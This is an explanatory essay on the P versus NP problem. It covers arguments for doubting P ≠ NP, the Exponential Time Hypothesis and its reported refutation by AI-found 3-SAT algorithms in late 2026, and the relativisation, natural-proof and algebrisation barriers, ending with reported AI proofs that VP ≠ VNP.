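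The events of autumn 2026 have changed that second belief more than the first. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 24 November that the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. It rose to 96 per cent after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The next day he wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

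Fortnow disagrees about the timing. In June he couldn't get an AI system to produce a full Lean proof that P stays the same when the yes- and no-answers are swapped, which is trivial to prove on paper, and he cited this as a sign of AI's limits. By the end of October OpenAI had published a Lean proof of its new satisfiability algorithm, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) Fortnow said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. He still thought P versus NP needed techniques that AI wouldn't find on its own. On 3 December he repeated in Computational Complexity that he believes P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines, though he would be happy to be wrong about either.

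## The case for doubting that P differs from NP

Most of the evidence that P and NP differ comes from failed searches for fast algorithms. Doubters can accept that these searches failed and still question how good people are at finding algorithms. They gained a new example in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms for 3-SAT that are faster than most specialists had thought possible, though still far too slow to show that P = NP.

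### Knuth's and Williams's doubts

The best-known doubter is Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*. In a 2014 interview he said he had come to believe that P = NP. He thinks that some algorithm solves every n-bit problem in NP in nᴹ steps, for some fixed whole number M, but that nobody will ever know M. He finds it hard to believe that, if P ≠ NP, so many brilliant people would have failed to discover why. He also argues that if M can be unimaginably large, so many algorithms take nᴹ steps that he can't believe they all fail.

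The argument from numbers applies equally to chess on an n × n board, where it gives the wrong answer. Just as many algorithms could be tried there, but the time hierarchy theorem implies that they all fail, however large M is. Knuth would need some reason to think that SAT is different.

His idea that an algorithm could exist without anyone being able to write it down has a precedent. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour studied properties of networks that survive deleting points, deleting links and merging linked points. They proved that a finite list of forbidden networks describes each such property, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can check a network against the list. For networks that can be drawn on paper without crossings, the list has two entries. For networks that can be placed in space so that no loop is knotted, mathematicians have found more than 200 entries and don't know whether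 there are others. They know a fast test for this property exists, but they can't write out the list it needs.

Ryan Williams of MIT is a more moderate doubter. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), he put the probability that P ≠ NP at 80 per cent. He gave 70 per cent to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies P ≠ NP, and only 25 per cent to a stronger version.

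### Algorithms that experts did not expect

In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a Moscow seminar that multiplying two n-digit numbers probably required about n² steps, as the school method does. Within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had found a faster way. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method multiplies four pairs of digits. Karatsuba's method needs only three products:

- 1 × 3 = 3
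- 2 × 4 = 8
- (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21

The number of tens is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. For long numbers, one splits each number in half and repeats the trick on the halves, which takes about n¹·⁵⁸⁵ steps for n-digit numbers. Ignoring constants, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers this way takes about 57,000 steps instead of a million.

In 1986 David Barrington studied programs that look at one input bit at a time and can only remember which of five states they are in. He showed that such a program can tell whether most of its input bits are 1 in a polynomial number of steps. Researchers had expected this to be impossible, since five states aren't enough to keep a count. In 2025 Williams showed that a Turing machine computation that takes t steps can be redone with only about √(t log t) units of memory. The previous bound, t/log t, had stood for about 50 years.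 For a trillion steps, ignoring constants, the new bound is about 6 million units and the old one about 25 billion.

These cases show that experts' intuitions about what is impossible can be badly wrong. They are weaker evidence that P = NP, because none of them produced a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Karatsuba, for example, sped up a task that was already feasible.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis claims

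Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT might need only slightly more than polynomial time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it needs much more. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a fixed δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. Among the faster algorithms found since then, Kovacs-Deak (2021) mentions a deterministic one that takes about 1.3303ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.41n), and a randomised one that takes about 1.308ⁿ, or about 2^(0.39n). If ETH is true, better algorithms might reduce the factors 0.41 and 0.39, but never below δ.

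Researchers wanted such a hypothesis because P ≠ NP only rules out polynomial time. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) point out in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* that either all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time or none can, but the time needed to solve them exactly varies widely. Under ETH, a translation from 3-SAT to another problem gives a much more precise limit. For instance, a formula with s variables and clauses in total can be turned into a network without crossings that has about s² points. This network contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point once, exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If an algorithm could find such a route among N points in 2^(N⁰·⁴) steps, it would solve the formula in about 2^(s⁰·⁸) steps, which ETH rules out. The same reasoning excludes any exponent that grows more slowly than √N.

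Over 800 papers contain limits of this kind, according to a figure from Anthropic cited in Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look.

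### The algorithms of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a paper called *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. It describes a deterministic algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of any formula whose clauses have at most k literals, for any fixed k. The claimed running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where O stands for an unstated constant factor. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the log log n disappears. Either way, the exponent divided by n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(δn) for every δ > 0. Counting also answers the yes-or-no question, since a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count isn't 0.

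Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours later, with essentially the same bound. Both companies date their models' discoveries to 16 October. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

The algorithms rely on counting being easier when a formula splits into separate parts. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, we can count the satisfying assignments for each group and multiply the two counts. This means trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this because their clauses connect all the variables.

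OpenAI's paper gets round this by changing the formula gradually until it does split. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate the idea with two clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

We give each variable and clause the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Five of the eight assignments satisfy this formula, the four with x₂ = 1 and the one with x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0. To count them with algebra, we multiply the values of the two clauses and add up the products over all eight assignments. If we replace x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number we can choose, the sum becomes 5 − 2T.

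At T = 0 this is the original formula, and the sum is 5. At T = 1 the second clause becomes x₃ ∨ x₃, so the two clauses no longer share a variable. The clause on x₁ and x₂ has three satisfying assignments and the clause on x₃ has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm calculates the sum at T = 1, where this is easy, and its slope there, −2. Since the graph is a straight line, these two numbers give the sum at T = 0, which is 5.

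For larger formulas the graph is a curve, and the algorithm needs its height and several rates of change at many values of T. The groups also can't be separated completely, so the algorithm has to go through every combination of a few totals from each group, such as how many of its variables are true. Smaller groups are quicker to count but require more totals. Most of the proof is about keeping the number of steps for all of this below 2ⁿ. The method gives a slightly worse bound than the one above, which OpenAI proves in an appendix by combining tables of numbers along a network.

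Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables, in stages. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, each stage squares the number of tables and reduces the exponent per shared bit by a constant factor. With a factor of 1/√2, ten stages reduce the exponent to 1/32 of its original size but raise the number of tables to the power of 1,024. This is why the saving is only about √log n.

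### The Lean check and the review

OpenAI says the Lean check of its proof finished on 17 October. The check covers a slightly weaker running time than the paper claims, but still enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic also published Lean files. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expects OpenAI's proof to survive, but he pointed out that people still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the paper's claim, Tamindir reports.

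Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are leading an independent review. They asked OpenAI for all the raw data and stressed that their participation does not certify the result, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. The academics taking part are unpaid and free to publish their conclusions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. The arrangement is still controversial. A day before the announcement, an advisory panel on mathematics had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers earlier access than others.

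The three don't seem to have published a verdict yet. In November 2026, Molter still wrote "if the reported bounds hold" in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, while Brunner and colleagues treated ETH as false. Two separate proofs with Lean files make a basic error unlikely, though not impossible.

### What becomes of the results that relied on ETH

Brunner and colleagues found that most of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n⁰·⁹⁹) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms aren't nearly this fast, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. For the Hamiltonian cycle problem above, the hypothesis still rules out exponents such as N⁰·⁴⁹.

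The Satisfiability Hypothesis can't replace ETH where the difference is only a logarithm in the exponent. Suppose the points of a network form a grid with k rows and k columns, and we want to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. Trying every choice takes kᵏ = 2^(k log₂ k) steps. ETH implies that no algorithm can do much better, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ steps. For k = 1,000, trying every choice takes 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps, while such an algorithm would take about 10³⁰¹. Molter recovers some limits of this precision from a different assumption, which concerns finding k mutually linked points when k is small compared with the network.

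An algorithm has replaced at least one limit. The Cluster Editing problem asks whether adding or deleting at most k links can divide a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. For more than a decade, the fastest method took about 1.62ᵏ steps, and ETH ruled out a subexponential one. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into an algorithm for Cluster Editing.

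This doesn't work for every NP-complete problem. If the solution has to be a connected part of a network with n points, the natural formula has about n log n variables. Substituting that number for n in the exponent n/√log n gives about n√log n, which is a worse bound than the 2ⁿ from trying every set of points. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems with this obstacle.

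### How far subexponential time is from polynomial time

The table compares running times for a formula with a million variables. The second row uses the new bound for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, assuming that the logarithms are natural and the unknown constant is 1.

| Running time | Steps for n = 1,000,000 | What such an algorithm for 3-SAT would show |
|---|---|---|
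| 2ⁿ | 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | Nothing, since this is trying every assignment |
| 2^(n/√ln n) | 10⁸¹⁰⁰⁰ | ETH is false |
| 2^(√n) | 10³⁰¹ | The Satisfiability Hypothesis is false too |
| 2^((log₂ n)²) | 10¹²⁰ | Every problem in NP takes at most quasi-polynomial time |
| n³ | 10¹⁸ | P = NP |

Written as a power of 2, n³ is about 2⁶⁰ here, compared with 2²⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ for the new bound. Doubling n multiplies n³ by 8 but nearly squares the number of steps in the second row.

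The real constant is much larger than 1. Dias and Lima traced it through OpenAI's proof for random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, roughly the density at which such formulas stop being satisfiable, and got about 600,000. With that constant, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only if n, the number of variables, has more than 500 billion binary digits, which would take over 60 gigabytes to store.

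Anthropic's algorithm has a smaller constant. *Lowered crossover points*, a preprint written with the company's Claude models, compares it with the best earlier counting methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the preprint's improvements lower the point where the algorithm overtakes those methods from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The preprint also argues that no algorithm of the same general design can help with arbitrary 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

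For the same reasons, the result does not by itself break encryption. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A formula describing the cipher also needs variables for the intermediate steps, perhaps 10,000 in all. Even with a constant of 1, the new bound for 10,000 variables is about 2³³⁰⁰ steps, so trying every key would be much faster. RSA has also remained in use for decades despite subexponential factoring algorithms. Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption, and Tamindir, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company had checked and was reasonably sure it didn't. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

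In the same interview, Williams, a prominent sceptic of ETH, said that he felt vindicated, although in 2019 he had thought ETH more likely true than false. His estimates that year implied a 20 per cent probability that P = NP and a 10 per cent probability that P ≠ NP but ETH is false. Someone who held these views and then learned only that ETH is false would have to raise the probability of P = NP from 20 per cent to 20/30, or 67 per cent.

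Aaronson's probability of P = NP rose only from 3 to 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, this is consistent with having already thought it 60 per cent likely that ETH was false. Nobody calculates such opinions so strictly, but the rough numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Refuting ETH is weak evidence for P = NP if 3-SAT could easily take slightly less than fully exponential time without being anywhere near polynomial, but strong evidence if the main reason to doubt ETH was a suspicion that P = NP.

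### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, one of the discoverers of NP-completeness, described an algorithm that, if P = NP, finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever one exists. Anyone can already write this algorithm down, unlike the one Knuth imagined.

The algorithm works in rounds and tries every possible program. In round i, it runs each program with ℓ bits, for every ℓ up to i, for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. It treats the output as an assignment and checks it against the formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the search stops. Round 3 looks like this:

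| Program length | Number of programs | Steps for each | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Most of these programs produce nonsense, but the check rejects it. Suppose that some program with ℓ bits finds satisfying assignments in t steps. The search reaches a round that gives this program t steps after a total of about

2^ℓ × t × 2(ℓ + log₂ t)

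steps, not counting the checks. The program's length ℓ is the same for every formula, so 2^ℓ is a constant. If t grows as a polynomial in n, the total does too. And if P = NP, such a program exists, because a fast yes-or-no algorithm for SAT can find a satisfying assignment one variable at a time.

The constant makes Levin's search useless. For a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, it includes a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹. If the program took n³ steps for n variables, Levin's search would need about 10³¹⁰ steps for 100 variables, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every assignment. It would become faster than trying every assignment at about 1,040 variables, when both need more than 10³¹³ steps.

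If the formula is unsatisfiable, the search never stops. A user who knew the constant and the polynomial could calculate when to give up, but a proof that P = NP might not provide either. Running an exhaustive search alongside would guarantee an answer, but it would take exponential time.

P = NP could be true, and a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems could be widely known, without making any real problem easier to solve. NP-complete problems can also be manageable in practice if P ≠ NP. Engineers regularly use programs called SAT solvers on chip-design formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because these formulas have regularities that the solvers exploit. P versus NP is about the worst case, which may never come up in practice.

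### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, as far as anyone can prove. They differ in whether hard problems exist, whether people can find them, and whether those problems are useful for keeping secrets.

| World | What is true there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong | Finding solutions is about as easy as checking them, and nearly all encryption fails |
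| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but finding a hard instance takes about as long as solving it | Life is much as in Algorithmica |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | Many problems are hard, but one-way functions don't exist |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | People who already share a key can communicate in secret |
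| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public line |

Most cryptographers work on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania. But proving P ≠ NP would rule out only the main version of Algorithmica. In Heuristica, for example, P differs from NP, but a code-maker can't produce hard problems any faster than a code-breaker can solve them.

The new 3-SAT algorithms don't rule out any of Impagliazzo's five worlds, because he defined the worlds by polynomial time. That definition also limits how much the worlds reveal about everyday life. If Knuth is right and the exponent M is astronomically large, we live in Algorithmica but will never notice, because every practical attempt to break a code will fail just as it would in Cryptomania.

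### Could the question be unprovable?

A different kind of doubt is that mathematicians may never be able to prove either answer. Most of mathematics can be derived from a standard list of axioms called ZFC. A statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC can't disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can't prove it either (both results assume that ZFC is consistent).

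P versus NP would still have an answer if it were independent of ZFC, because either some program solves SAT within a polynomial number of steps or no program does. If P = NP were true but unprovable, some program would solve SAT that quickly for every formula, but nobody could prove from ZFC that it did.

There is little evidence that P versus NP is independent of ZFC. Only four of the 100 people in Gasarch's first poll thought it was. Cohen's method can't prove independence here, because it changes which infinite sets exist without changing the truth of any statement about programs and whole numbers. In 1976 Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft constructed an oracle for which the corresponding question is independent. But the oracle's definition includes a search through proofs in the axiom system, so the result comes from Gödel-style self-reference and has little to do with SAT. In 1995 Alexander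 Razborov showed, under a cryptographic assumption, that certain weak systems of arithmetic can't prove strong lower bounds on circuits. These systems are much weaker than ZFC, which might still be able to prove such bounds.

A 1992 theorem by Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi makes one strong kind of independence seem unlikely. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program meant to solve SAT must go wrong on some formula. Suppose we could calculate, from the text of each program, a size by which its first mistake must occur. A computer could then check the claim "every such program goes wrong by its limit" one program at a time. Ben-David and Halevi considered Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, with every true claim that can be checked case by case in this way added as an axiom. If this enlarged system can't prove P ≠ NP, the first mistakes must come later than any limit Peano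 arithmetic can deal with. Roughly speaking, they showed that SAT would then have algorithms that take barely more than polynomial time for infinitely many input lengths.

So anyone who thinks P ≠ NP is unprovable in this strong sense must also accept that SAT is very nearly easy, at least for some input lengths. The theorem doesn't rule out the milder possibility that P ≠ NP follows from a true claim about whole numbers that ZFC cannot prove.

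## Why P versus NP has resisted proof, and what the 2026 results change

Theorists have proved that most of their methods can't settle P versus NP, though nobody has shown that the problem is unprovable. Three theorems, called barriers, each rule out a whole family of arguments. In June 2026 Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there was no viable approach to the problem. Five months later, AI systems proved several lower bounds that specialists had thought were far out of reach. A lower bound is the minimum amount of a resource that every algorithm or circuit for a problem is proved to need. Researchers now disagree about whether the methods behind these proofs can settle P versus NP.

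### Relativisation

The proof that P ≠ EXP uses an exponential-time program that simulates each polynomial-time program on some input and gives the opposite answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the simulated programs work, so it still holds if all programs can query an oracle. When a simulated program queries the oracle, the simulator makes the same query and passes on the answer. Theorists call such a proof relativising. A relativising proof that P and NP are equal, or that they differ, would hold for every oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay ruled out both kinds of proof by building one oracle that makes the classes equal and another that makes them differ.

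Oracle A is so powerful that having a proposed solution to check gives a program no extra power. A answers any question of the form "does a y₁ exist such that, for all y₂, a y₃ exists, and so on, that makes this formula true?" Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into such a question in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time program with A can solve them all. A polynomial-time checker with A can solve no more, because an ordinary machine with polynomial memory can try every possible solution in turn and work out A's answers itself. With this oracle, P and NP therefore both equal PSPACE.

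Oracle B is a set of bit strings, and a query asks whether a given string is in the set. The problem is to decide, for an input of n ones, whether B contains any string of length n. Such a string is a solution that takes one query to check, so the problem is in NP with this oracle. To keep it out of P, Baker, Gill and Solovay went through a list of all programs with polynomial time limits and did the following for each:

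1. Choose an n greater than the length of any string that has come up so far, and large enough that the program makes fewer than 2ⁿ queries.
2. Run the program on the input of n ones. Answer "no" to every query about a string whose place in B isn't settled yet, and keep to those answers later.
3. If the program says "yes", leave all strings of length n out of B. If it says "no", add one that it didn't ask about.

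The program is wrong in both cases. If it takes n³ steps, for example, n = 10 is large enough. It makes at most 1,000 queries, but there are 1,024 strings of length 10, so it leaves at least 24 of them unqueried.

This barrier rules out diagonalisation and any other argument that uses programs only by running them. Fortnow was pessimistic in June largely because of it, since he knew of no way to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general except by simulating them. A proof that examines the steps of a computation may still work. The Cook–Levin translation, for example, doesn't relativise. Each of its clauses compares a few neighbouring cells of a table, but an oracle's answer depends on the whole query, so no small clause can check it.

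### Natural proofs

In the 1980s many researchers turned to Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates for inputs of a fixed length. A polynomial-time algorithm yields a circuit with polynomially many gates for every input length. So proving that SAT needs more than polynomially many gates would show that P ≠ NP.

A counting argument shows that almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, but it doesn't identify any of them. The known lower bounds for functions that someone can write down are far smaller. In October 2026, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* gave the record as about 3.1n gates, with a preprint reporting 3.5n. For 3-SAT itself, *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives a lower bound of about 2.43n.

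Researchers did much better against weaker circuits. In the 1980s they proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many gates to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. This holds even if each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. The proof fixes many of the inputs at random. Suppose an AND gate has 100 inputs, and each has a ¼ chance of being fixed to 0. A single 0 forces the gate to output 0, and the chance that none of its inputs is fixed to 0 is about 3 in 10 trillion. Once enough inputs are fixed this way, a small shallow circuit gives a constant output, while parity still depends on every input that remains free.

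In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why nobody had managed to extend such proofs to general circuits. The proofs all rely on some property of functions, here roughly "doesn't become constant when most inputs are fixed". Razborov and Rudich call a proof natural if its property meets three conditions:

- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A sizeable share of all functions have it.
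- Given the full table of a function's outputs, a program can test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table.

They compared this with a tool from cryptography called a pseudorandom function family, a large collection of functions that each have a small circuit and a secret key. Without the key, no feasible test can distinguish a member of the family from a function whose outputs came from coin tosses. Cryptographers can build such families from any sufficiently strong one-way function. But a natural property would provide such a test, because functions in the family have small circuits and so never have the property, while coin-toss functions often do.

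The table for a function of 20 bits has about a million entries. A test that takes the square of that number of steps finishes in 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the key has 128 bits, trying all keys at the same speed would take about 10²² years. A natural proof that SAT needs large circuits would therefore provide a way to break ciphers.

The barrier rules out most combinatorial arguments about general circuits, but only if strong one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. It doesn't affect diagonalisation, which deals with one specially constructed function instead of a property that many functions share. The barrier also led to a new line of research on how hard it is to prove that problems are hard. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), that difficulty is closely connected with how hard it is to spot hidden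 patterns in data that look random.

### Algebrisation

By 1990 theorists had a technique, arithmetisation, that didn't relativise. It turns a formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but one can also evaluate it when they take values such as 5, which have no logical meaning.

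Those extra values let a verifier check claims about a huge number of assignments. Suppose a powerful but untrustworthy prover claims that x₁ ∨ x₂ has three satisfying assignments. The verifier asks for the sum of the polynomial over x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, with x₁ left as a variable. The correct answer is x₁ + 1, which equals 1 at x₁ = 0 and 2 at x₁ = 1, for a total of 3 as claimed. The verifier then picks a random number for x₁, say 5, and compares x₁ + 1 = 6 with the polynomial itself, which gives 5 for x₂ = 0 and 1 for x₂ = 1. A prover who claimed four assignments would have to send a different line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the random check would almost certainly catch the false claim. With more variables, the verifier repeats this one variable at a time. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used the method to check counts of satisfying assignments,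 and Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE.

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetisation can't settle P versus NP either. They gave one side of the comparison both an oracle and a polynomial that extends it, which agrees with the oracle on 0s and 1s but can also be queried at other numbers. They found that the known results based on arithmetisation still hold after this change, and said that such results algebrise. Then they adapted the two oracles of 1975. They could reuse A, the oracle that makes P equal to NP, because a machine with polynomial memory can also calculate the extending polynomial.

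Oracle B was harder to construct, because a polynomial's values can reveal a hidden string. In the one-bit case, B contains either nothing or the string 1, and the simplest polynomials for these two cases are 0 and x. A single query at x = 2 returns 0 or 2, which reveals which case holds. But the polynomial x(2 − x) also equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and it returns 0 at x = 2. A program that has queried only x = 2 therefore can't distinguish it from the empty oracle. Aaronson and Wigderson proved that this works for n bits too. After fewer than 2ⁿ queries, there is always a polynomial of degree at most 2 in each variable that equals 1 at one n-bit string and 0 at all the others, and that also equals 0 at every point the program queried.

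Algebrisation blocks arguments that combine arithmetisation with diagonalisation, even though these can avoid the other two barriers. Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf used this combination in 1998 to prove that a class of problems with exponentially long, randomised checks has no polynomial-size circuits. Researchers still use the barrier to judge what a technique can do. For example, *How Much Randomness is Needed to Convert MA Protocols to AM Protocols?* (2026) discusses whether algebrising methods could prove its main conjecture.

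### Williams's lower bound from an algorithm

In 2010 Ryan Williams proved a lower bound that gets past all three barriers. It concerns ACC circuits, which have a fixed number of layers and, besides the usual gates, gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is a multiple of some fixed number such as 6. The other class involved is NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, in which checking a solution may take exponential time. Williams showed that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size ACC circuits. His proof goes roughly as follows:

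1. Assume the opposite. Take a problem in NEXP whose solutions take 2ⁿ steps to check and can't be checked much faster. A version of the time hierarchy theorem supplies one.
2. Translate the check into a formula, as Cook and Levin did. The formula has about 2ⁿ clauses, but it is so regular that a small circuit can produce any clause from its number.
3. If the formula is satisfiable, the assumption implies that it has a regular satisfying assignment too. A small ACC circuit gives the value of any variable from its number.
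4. Use that circuit as the supplied solution. Combining it with the circuit for the clauses gives an ACC circuit with about n inputs, which outputs 1 if the assignment breaks the clause with the given number.
5. Check that no input makes this circuit output 1. Trying them all takes 2ⁿ steps, but Williams had found an algorithm for ACC circuits that is slightly faster.

The solutions can then be checked faster than the hierarchy theorem allows, which is a contradiction. The algorithm in step 5 uses the circuit's internal structure, which a method that treats the circuit as an oracle couldn't do. The argument ends with diagonalisation, so it isn't a natural proof.

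The result is a long way from P ≠ NP, because NEXP is far larger than NP and ACC circuits are far weaker than general ones. But the method turns better algorithms into lower bounds. Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola later used it to show that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, then exponential-time programs with an NP oracle can solve some problem that has no linear-size Boolean circuits. If the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are correct, that conclusion now holds.

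### How Williams simulates time t in about √t space

Williams proved in 2025 that a computation of t steps needs only about √(t log t) units of memory, a result that concerns P and PSPACE. He divides the computation into blocks of b steps. A Turing machine can visit only about b squares during a block, so recording the block's result takes about b bits. Each result depends on the results of a few earlier blocks, and tracing these dependencies back from the last block gives a tree with up to t/b levels. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores b bits for each level, or t bits in all, which saves no memory.

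James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a way to evaluate such trees with much less memory, by working in registers that already hold other data. Suppose two registers hold 7 and 4, which another part of the computation needs, and the program wants to add the product of x = 2 and y = 3 to a third register. It may add x and y to the first two registers and later subtract them again. So it can calculate

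(7 + 2)(4 + 3) − (7 + 2)4 − 7(4 + 3) + 7 × 4 = 63 − 36 − 49 + 28 = 6

Every term except xy cancels, regardless of what the two registers held, and both registers return to their original contents. Evaluating the whole tree this way takes about b + (t/b) log b bits, and the two terms are roughly equal when b is about √(t log t).

Therefore, some problems solvable with memory proportional to n can't be solved in n¹·⁹⁹ steps. Proving P ≠ PSPACE the same way would require reducing the memory from about t⁰·⁵ to t raised to any power above 0, however small. That would still leave P versus NP open.

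In June 2026, Fortnow wrote that circuit complexity, algebraic geometry and the study of proof lengths had all stalled well below the full power of polynomial time. Besides a quadratic lower bound for SAT, he suggested proving that a deterministic program can simulate any polynomial-time randomised one in subexponential time, which he thought should be vastly easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### The permanent and the determinant

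Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in 1979. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), they are:

- determinant: 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2
- permanent: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10

For larger matrices, each product contains exactly one entry from every row and every column. The permanent is the sum of all such products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. A 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion products, as NDTV notes.

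The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute, because they keep it unchanged when a multiple of one row is subtracted from another. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second leaves the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. Repeating this until there are only zeros below the diagonal takes about n³/3 multiplications, or about 330,000 for a 100 × 100 matrix. The same step changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so this method doesn't work for the permanent. The best known methods for computing it take about 2ⁿ steps.

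VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP. They concern the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute polynomials. VP contains the polynomials that a polynomial number of these operations can compute (with a limit on their degree). VNP contains sums of such polynomials over all ways of setting some of the variables to 0 or 1. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) describes P versus NP as a question about the power of asking whether some string of bits meets a condition, and VP versus VNP as a question about the power of summing over all strings of bits. The determinant is in VP. Valiant proved that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, except over fields of characteristic 2 (number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0), where plus and minus are the same and the permanent therefore equals the determinant.

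### The two proofs of 23 November 2026

Progress on the permanent had been slow. Researchers had proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't compute it with polynomially many operations, and *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) describes this result as valid over every field. In August 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a lower bound of n² log log n for unrestricted circuits, which Aaronson called the most exciting of ten results the company had just announced. Even this bound was barely larger than the input, since an n × n matrix has n² entries.

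On 23 November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published another about six hours later, according to РБК-Україна. Both companies attributed their proofs to internal models. The claimed lower bounds on the number of operations for an n × n permanent are

Anthropic: exp(Ω(log^{4/3} n))
OpenAI: exp(Ω(log^{5/4} n))

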